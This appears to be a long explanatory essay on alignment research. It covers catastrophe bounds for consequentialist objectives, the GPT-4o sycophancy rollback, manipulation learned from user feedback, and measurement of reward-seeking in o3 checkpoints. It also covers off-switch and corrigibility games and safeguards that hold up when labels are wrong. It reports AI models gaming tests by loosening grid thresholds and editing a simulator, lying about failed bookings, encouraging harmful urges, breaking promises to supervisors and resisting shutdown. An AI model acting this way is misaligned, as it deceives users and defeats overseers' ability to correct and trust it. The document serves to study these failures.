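Most known examples of reward hacking are fairly harmless, including the invalid tool calls that Cursor's coding agent learned to make. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what would happen if the optimiser were extremely capable. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the system achieved it. Here, an outcome is the whole course of events that follows deployment. The alternative is to score actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate people, but then the system is unlikely to discover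 anything that people don't already know how to do.

They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- **Contemporary value** is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best average result from a highly capable system that pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. Such a robot might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern.

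They assume that primordial value is much the lower of the two, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between them. They then prove a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true objective if a capable system is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

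For example, let the threshold be 0.5, the other probability 0.01, and attainability one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two plans provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, whereas the operators of NPO gave 16 overrides in a year.

The requirement is so large because the designers write the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. The objective has to contain a long list of safe alternatives, because any single safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable.

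The theorem depends on four conditions:

1. The designers fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment.
2. The system then knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy score.
3. Which outcomes are good is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.
4. The true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about any other.

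The last condition is the hardest to accept, because operators who dislike one outage will dislike most others, and reward models work only because judgments carry over to similar cases. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known groups and that all outcomes in a group have the same value. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

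That seems doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. A capable system may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of events on a power grid, but be almost certain to produce some sequence in which the lights stay on. If people's wants divide the world into a few such groups, attainability is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem therefore supports serious concern only if what people care about varies in a great many independent ways.

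The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so its code still passes. Both scores look excellent, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

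The formal definition fits this example awkwardly, because the utility's alternative to the agent is a grid run by people, not by a random policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, uses reference points that fit better. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. The closer the result is to orthogonal value, the more of the benefit of past human effort the agent has undone. If baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might score 99.9, while an agent that blacks out a country might score 20.

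Limiting the system's capability can make it both safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy containing very little information can improve on contemporary value, as long as the system optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The three repair plans follow the same pattern, with acceptability rising from 0.74 to 0.86 before it collapses. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and strength of optimisation exist, and a company would still have to find them.

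### Does it help to keep updating the objective?

Continual adaptation violates the condition that the designers fix the objective in advance. Marklund and colleagues say that fixing it is "clearly not optimal". They suggest that a system could do better if people gave feedback while watching it act, if it asked them about outcomes it was unsure of, and if it used its surroundings to learn what they want. They leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe, and whether their result applies to models that stop learning once deployed, since such models do not explicitly optimise anything.

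In their own model, the benefit could be enormous. In its simplest version, outcomes belong to separate groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. An objective written in advance has to cover every group, but an operator who gives feedback after the system has found the attainable group has to cover only that one. With the numbers above, this lowers the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

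That saving requires the operator to judge an outcome before the system has committed to it. On the energy grid, loosening the thresholds would immediately reduce outages, so the first months of feedback would be favourable. The feedback would turn negative only after the blackout, too late to prevent it. An operator who saw the proposed change could reject it in a minute, but only if they understood that it would lead to a blackout.

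The objective is also fixed between updates. Cursor's loop has five hours between versions, which is fast for a coding assistant whose users can undo a bad edit, but an optimiser that controls thousands of links could do a lot of damage in that time. If the system's reward is the approval it will receive in future, updating does not remove the fixed objective, because the system can pursue approval as a goal in itself.

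Hard optimisation can also make later corrections more difficult. Gans proves that if the objective changes after training so that a different output is best, a policy trained hard enough on the old objective does worse than an idealised system that can still choose any output once the new objective is known. In the three-plan example, the policy with the highest acceptability pulls the link at once in fewer than 2% of cases. If the company then added enough capacity to make pulling the link at once the best plan, its operators would rarely see a proposal they could approve.

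## Can the system learn to please or change the people who give feedback?

Learning from feedback treats operators' judgments as information about what they want. But the system's own behaviour affects those judgments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour improves them. This can have three different effects, which are easy to confuse:

- **Pleasing people.** The system produces what people approve of, whether or not it serves them. The network's optimiser might learn to attach a cheerful summary to every repair plan because operators approve more plans that have one. What the operators want stays the same.
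- **Changing people.** The system alters what people want or how they judge. After a month of afternoon removals, the operators might stop minding them.
- **Aiming at the grader.** The system contains some representation of whatever scores it, and acts on what it expects that grader to reward. If it came to expect its scores from an automatic audit instead of from the operators, it would start to suit the audit.

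A company could check whether the system has learned to please operators by comparing their approvals with what later happened on the network. It could check whether operators' standards have changed by asking them to judge old cases again after a few months. Neither check would show whether the system is aiming for reward from its grader or for what the operators want, because both aims produce the same behaviour when the grader rewards exactly what the operators want.

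### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

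Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, then

candid answer = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.4 + 0.5w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57. If engineers separately test two changes that each raise w from 0 to 0.3, the candid answer stays well ahead in both tests. Together, the changes raise w to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's post reports no experiment that separates the effects of the real changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

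The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

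The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. Cursor's test of its coding agent had a similar weakness, since it measured reactions close to the implicit feedback used in training. The expert testers used a different standard, since they knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave and could judge the update against them.

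By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Wider use had exposed within days a problem that the small test had missed, which gives some support to the claim that further feedback corrects errors. But staff corrected this error by interpreting the evidence and withdrawing the model, and further training on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have made it worse.

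OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The longer-term measure should help when users come to regret a flattering answer, but it may not if they come to want more flattery.

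### Training on users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied much more harmful ways of winning approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used four settings:

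| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after making the choice | To leave out the drawbacks, so more users made it |
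| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking case resembles earlier examples in which evaluators approved wrong answers because they could not see the error. The users in the therapy-style chats gave good ratings because the model told them what they wanted to hear, not because they were missing a fact. In the advice setting, the model also changed what the users did.

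Not all real users would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group that rewarded encouragement of harmful urges and a group that rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user that hinted at how dependent or independent they were. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while advising the rest appropriately. The result also held when the background did not describe gameable users as gullible.

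Training favours a system that tells users apart and gives each the kind of reply they like. Suppose 98% of users like only sound advice, the other 2% like only encouragement, and a reply earns 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. Telling the two groups apart and giving each the reply it likes earns 1.00.

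The change would use little of a KL budget averaged over all users. If training raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.001 to 1, the KL divergence is about 6.9 for the users who receive it. If they are 2% of users and nothing changes for the others, the average is only 0.14.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original.

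The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the model still learned bad behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

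The study shows what training can do when some feedback rewards manipulation, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers simulated every user and wrote the instructions that made some of them gameable. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its output. So it can exploit weaknesses that labellers share, but it can't adapt to one person.

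### When the operator's standards move

The simulated users had fixed tastes, but real people's standards change, and a system can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* represents this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then affect both the outside world and the standard the person will use to judge the next action.

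In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects and rates the first exposure −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total becomes positive at the third exposure, so the system scores better by converting him. But before his conversion, Bob did not want to see such material even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

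The same could happen in the invented network, with less drama. Suppose a strict operator gives +1 for each day on which the optimiser waits for the maintenance window, and −2 for each day on which it pulls a link in the afternoon. After three days of afternoon removals without an outage, the operator relaxes. From then on they give +2 for a day with a removal and 0 for a day of waiting. Over n days, where n is at least three, the totals are

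always wait = n

always pull = −6 + 2(n − 3) = 2n − 12

The two totals are equal at 12 days. An optimiser that maximises the total over a week will wait, but one that maximises it over a month will pull links until the operator stops objecting. The paper proves a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average rating is higher in the second state, causing the change is the best policy over a long enough period.

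The company might decide to apply one standard to the whole month, but then it has to choose which:

| Who judges the 30 days | Always wait | Always pull |
|---|---|---|
| The operator as they were at the start | 30 | −60 |
| The operator as they are on each day | 30 | 48 |
| The operator as they are at the end | 30 | 60 |

**Judging by earlier wants** protects the strict operator's standard but also prevents it from being updated. If the company later adds enough capacity to make afternoon removals safe, the optimiser will still score them by the old standard. This approach can also make people unhappy. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry. Collecting new labels periodically might not help,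 because people the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

**Judging actions by what people want later** lets people learn from experience, and they often judge better in hindsight. But it also gives the system the strongest incentive to change what they want. In the network example, pulling links now beats waiting over any period of at least three days, instead of only after 12 days. The paper suggests that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models is similar, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

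**Judging by both** means accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Suppose doing nothing means waiting for the maintenance window. Each afternoon removal then loses 3 points by the strict standard, so only waiting qualifies. This is safe, but the company gains nothing from the optimiser. A better plan, such as adding a temporary link before the removal, could qualify if it beat waiting by both standards.

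The paper compares eight such rules. Each either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Optimising over a shorter period does not reliably help either. A recommender optimised only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though this loses users' trust later. Optimising over a longer period can account for that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored it.

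The ratings also can't show whether the operator's change of mind was for the worse. The operator may have been too cautious before and learned something true from three quiet days. The paper similarly notes that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Determining whether the change was for the worse requires evidence about the network, and three days provide very little. Even if each day's removal had a 10% chance of causing an outage, the operator would see three quiet days 73% of the time.

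The examples are deliberately small, and they assume the designer already knows how people's judgments will change. In practice, the company would have to estimate those changes too.

### Wishes about one's own wishes

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should set limits on the influence. In their proposal, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. They call these meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how one's own preferences may change:

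- The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
- The system should not shift their preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint is the most useful for the network. At each time step it measures

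influence = distance between average preferences with the system and average preferences under a baseline

and limits both the influence at any one step and the total over time. Preferences are not directly observable, but Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. The company could give the same 50 old repair cases every month to the operators who use the optimiser and to a team that works without it. If approval of afternoon removals rose from 10% to 40% in the first group and from 10% to 15% in the second, the influence would be about 25 percentage points.

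The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. Kanwal and Tran chose the five constraints, and they accept that other sets are possible. For example, an operator might want the system to cure them of excessive caution quickly. Someone also has to choose the baseline and the limits. A baseline of no intervention works badly when people would come to harm without help, as with addiction. For an educational system, the right comparison may be a human tutor.

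Two of the constraints also have weaknesses as written. The second relies on the person's preferences at the end, so the relaxed operator would endorse a month of afternoon removals. The third compares averages, so a system equally likely to make an operator much stricter or much laxer could appear to have no influence.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. They say the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so they would be lighter for a link optimiser than for a chatbot that someone confides in every day. Even without an agreed limit, the company could at least see from the repeated cases that its operators' standards were changing.

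### Does the system aim at its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader might be a program that runs tests, a reward model or a monitor. Since ordinary behaviour can't separate this from serving the developers, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader:

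1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much the behaviour differed.

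The researchers did not simply put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and adjust its behaviour. They described two opposed parties because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints were unlikely to be just more responsive to the documents.

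Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
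|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

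This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about its grader, at least on these tasks. How far the finding extends is less certain, because it comes from one training run and most of the tasks were short and simple. The trend in coding style was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but smaller and mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways.

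Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the ones trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in another.

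*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the main result on a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have become reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced it as intended. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this second possibility makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

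*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, in a training run of 10,000 attempts, a trick that works on only one task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if the attempts are split equally among 10 tasks, but only 10 chances if they are split among 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000 attempts in either case.

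In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Engineers often broaden the training when a system has learned a narrow trick. If the toy model is right, this could make a general habit of pleasing the grader more likely. The o3 results don't test this, because they come from a single run that didn't compare different amounts of variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

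### Optimisers with no model of their operators

Many of the systems that learn from operators are far simpler than o3. NPO keeps a score for each type of situation, and the heating controller adjusts a few settings in response to "better" and "worse". Neither represents a grader, so neither can be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense. Reward-seeking would become a concern again if the company had a large language model write the repair plans and trained it on the operators' approvals.

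The system can learn to please people without such a model. If operators like plans with cheerful summaries, NPO's score for those plans will rise whether or not the plans are good.

A simple optimiser can also change people without having a model of them. Suppose NPO's bandit keeps each confidence threshold for a whole shift. At a threshold of 0.5 it sends the operators 60 proposals, and they soon stop checking and approve 97%. At 0.8 it sends 15, which they check properly, and they approve 90%. The bandit counts only likes and overrides, so it will learn to choose 0.5, which tires the operators. If it chose a new threshold for every proposal, the tired operators would approve proposals at every threshold, so tiring them would give 0.5 no advantage over the others.

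Such an optimiser is still much more limited than a chatbot. It can influence operators only through the few settings it controls, and it can treat them differently only if something in its input distinguishes them. NPO logs which operator made each override, but engineers could keep that out of the data it learns from. Even then, an optimiser that needs the time of day to respect the maintenance window could learn which shift approves the most.

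## Which safeguards still work when the labels are wrong?

A safeguard should still work when the operators are mistaken and do not know it. Requiring a second approval adds little protection if both operators rely on the same faulty view. For example, if the network's screen does not show spare capacity, a second operator at the same screen will probably approve the same bad removal as the first.

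### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system should therefore treat the objective as evidence of what the designers want in those situations, not as a definition of what they want everywhere.

In their example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her objective does not penalise it, and a robot that took the objective literally might drive straight through. Inverse reward design works backwards from the objective she wrote to the ones she might have meant:

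P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the design situations)

where β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. On maps without lava, it makes no difference whether an objective penalises lava. Alice could have written the same objective either way, so it does not show that she thinks lava is safe.

Suppose the network's designers were thinking of quiet nights when they chose repair speed as the objective. Spare capacity never ran short on those nights, so an objective that also protected capacity would have led to the same repairs. On Tuesday afternoon, the two objectives lead to different choices. Pulling link 12 is worth +2 if only speed matters and −3 if capacity matters too, while waiting is worth 0 either way.

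An optimiser that is uncertain about its objective may still remove the link. If it gives the speed-only objective a 90% chance of being right, pulling the link is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 on average, so it pulls the link. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot judge each step by the worst of a sample of plausible objectives. By that standard, pulling the link scores −3, so the optimiser waits.

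In simulations, this made the robot much less likely to enter lava, even when it had no category for lava and received only raw sensor readings. The robot did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The method also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, and it needs something close to the true objective among its candidates. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea: designers write a separate objective for each environment, and the method combines these as evidence about the true objective.

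The method helps when the designers were right about the situations they considered and did not address the rest. It does not model systematic mistakes. If a bad screen led operators to approve afternoon removals for a month, a learner that applied the method to their labels would count those approvals as good evidence about afternoons.

### Is it worth asking the operator?

In an assistance game, a person and a system share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to work it out from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small version to study when such a system would let a person switch it off. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

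Suppose pulling link 12 is worth +2 or −3 with equal chance. The optimiser can't tell which, but the operator can.

pull at once = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

stop = 0

ask = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Asking is best because the operator approves only the good removals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the system thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

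If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, then

ask = 0.5 × (1 − e) × 2 + 0.5 × e × (−3) = 1 − 2.5e

The value of asking falls to zero when the operator's error rate, e, reaches 0.4, and above that the optimiser does better to drop the proposal. Dropping it is safe enough, but if removing the link is worth +3 or −2 instead, pulling it at once is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 1.5 − 2.5e. Above the same 40% error rate, the optimiser then does better to pull the link without asking.

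These sums also assume that taking up the operator's attention doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result depends on this assumption. If each question reduced the payoff by 0.5, asking would stop being worthwhile at e = 0.2 in the first example.

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. The last three operators below are all wrong half the time, with the removal again worth +2 or −3:

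| Operator | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| Always right | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Answers at random | −0.25 |
| Approves everything | −0.5 |

The last row most closely matches an operator whose screen hides spare capacity. An optimiser that assumes this operator is reliable expects 1 from asking but gets −0.5, the same as if it had never asked. The off switch protects the network from an overconfident optimiser only when operators can see the danger.

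Even a perfectly rational operator may not be worth asking every time if the two sides know different things. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
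|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only when the new version is running, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best strategy sometimes involves acting without asking the user. Giving the user more information can make it best for the assistant to ask less often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, leaving every decision to the user is optimal again. This is a good reason to show operators the optimiser's capacity measurements.

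### When the system has the wrong model

An optimiser has less reason to ask the operator as it becomes more confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that a removal is worth +2 rather than −3. Removing at once has an expected value of 1.75, while asking first has an expected value of 1.9 − 2.05e, where e is the operator's error rate. Asking is therefore worse if the operator errs more than about 7% of the time.

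A system can reasonably discount what someone says they want if its confidence about their preferences is justified. In an example from the LessWrong post *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, a system wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat their request for chocolate as a bias against admitting that they love vanilla.

Carey (2017) gives a more extreme case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. The system is uncertain about a number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. One course of action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it yields 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips the sign and the system calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. Because the system is uncertain only about θ and not about the formula, it expects 2 or 54 and goes ahead whatever it learns about θ, even if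 the person orders it to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases and takes 2.5 off the average, when the most anyone can earn in the game is 2.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes two partial remedies. The first is to err on the side of including more features in the robot's model. The paper found that a robot obeys too little if its model lacks a feature that people care about, whereas a robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more than it needs to but still learns what people want. The second is a trial period, ten orders long in the paper's simulations, in which the robot simply obeys while checking whether any objective it can represent would make each order the best choice. If many orders fail this check, a feature is probably missing and the robot should go on obeying.

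In the network, this could reveal that the optimiser has no data on spare capacity, because operators would keep refusing removals that look ideal on every feature it has. But the operators have to notice the shortage themselves. Carey objects that such remedies check for some modelling errors but leave the system exposed to all the others.

The system can also misread a person who makes no mistakes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot that helps someone build one of two block shapes. The robot interprets each block as if the person were working alone. If it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither of the person's two sensible moves can stop it from completing that shape. A robot that reads the move as a deliberate signal can identify the right shape immediately. The paper proves this for a restricted class of games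 and argues that such a robot responds better to people even when its model of them is inaccurate.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assumes they have one. The network's operators disagree from shift to shift, so as a group they may not have one.

### Helping to build an unknown house

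Earlier work had solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the game Minecraft when only the player knows the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The assistant trained with a simulated player based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

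Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the rest. So a system can plan under uncertainty about a complicated goal and learn from corrections during the task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in this game.

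The experiment also doesn't test wrong labels, because the training reward came from the true design. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant can efficiently learn to earn about 63% of the best joint reward. The proof similarly assumes that the assistant receives the true reward after every round, which nobody can supply for a data-centre network.

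Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training coding assistants in a similar way, with hidden tests of the finished program as the reward. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user never notices. In that design, the tests protect against the user's mistakes.

### Checks that do not ask the operator

*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks can help. Four language models ran simulated optical experiments, such as shaping a laser beam or reconstructing an object in three dimensions. After each action, the model received a performance score and, in some runs, physical residuals, which measure how far the experiment departs from particular physical conditions. The researchers separately compared the results with a physical reference that the models never saw.

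They counted how often an action raised the score without improving the result by the hidden reference, across 7,486 decisions:

| Instruction to the model | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise raising the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

In beam shaping, for example, the score could rise while light spread outside the intended region, but the residuals measured that stray light directly. Keeping the residuals separate also mattered. In another comparison, the rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the researchers combined all the residuals into one number, and 2.3% when they reported each one.

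This is strong evidence that separate physical measurements can correct a misleading score. For the network, these would be packet loss, customers' connection speeds and spare capacity, none of which depends on what an operator clicked. But engineers have to choose the measurements, so the check will miss any harm they did not think to measure. Optics is also an easier case because physics largely determines what counts as a good result.

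The models in these experiments used the residuals to choose actions, but Xu and colleagues did not train them to make the residuals look good. A check becomes less useful when a system optimises against it. Suppose 10% of the optimiser's plans are bad, and a check rejects nine in ten of the bad plans and none of the good ones. About 1% of the plans that pass are then bad. If the company trains the optimiser to pass the check, training discourages the bad plans that the check catches but not those it misses. If 10% of the optimiser's plans are still bad after training, but all of them are the kind that the check misses, the check rejects nothing and 10% of the plans that pass are bad.

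Engineers can cause a milder version of this without training. If they build 20 equally good versions and release the one that scores highest on a noisy check, that score will on average be almost two standard deviations too high. The company should therefore keep at least one check, like the hidden reference in OPERA, out of both training and the choice between versions. A bad result on that check should lead to an investigation. If engineers instead adjust the system until the result improves, they will need a new check.

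### Limits outside the learned objective

Fixed limits, such as NPO's safety rules, block certain actions however well they score under the learned objective. For example, a rule that at least 30% of capacity must stay free would prevent the removal of link 12 even if every operator had approved it.

In Carey's game, if the programmers hard-code the faulty system to shut down on command, the person can order a safe action first and then a shutdown if the system disobeys. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can avoid the states in which the shutdown command works, the faulty version avoids them, and the average is negative again. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, while if the reward only makes up for what it would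 lose, it still avoids the shutdown button whenever doing so brings any small advantage.

In the network, a rule against the "remove link" command would fail if the optimiser could instead lower the link's priority until it carried no traffic. A rule about spare capacity covers both actions, as long as the optimiser cannot alter the capacity readings.

Limits also don't prevent harms that nobody listed, and they don't make the permitted actions good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a system can be fully open to correction without being beneficial, and can be beneficial without being open to correction. An optimiser could obey every order to stop and still choose poor repairs when nobody tells it to stop.

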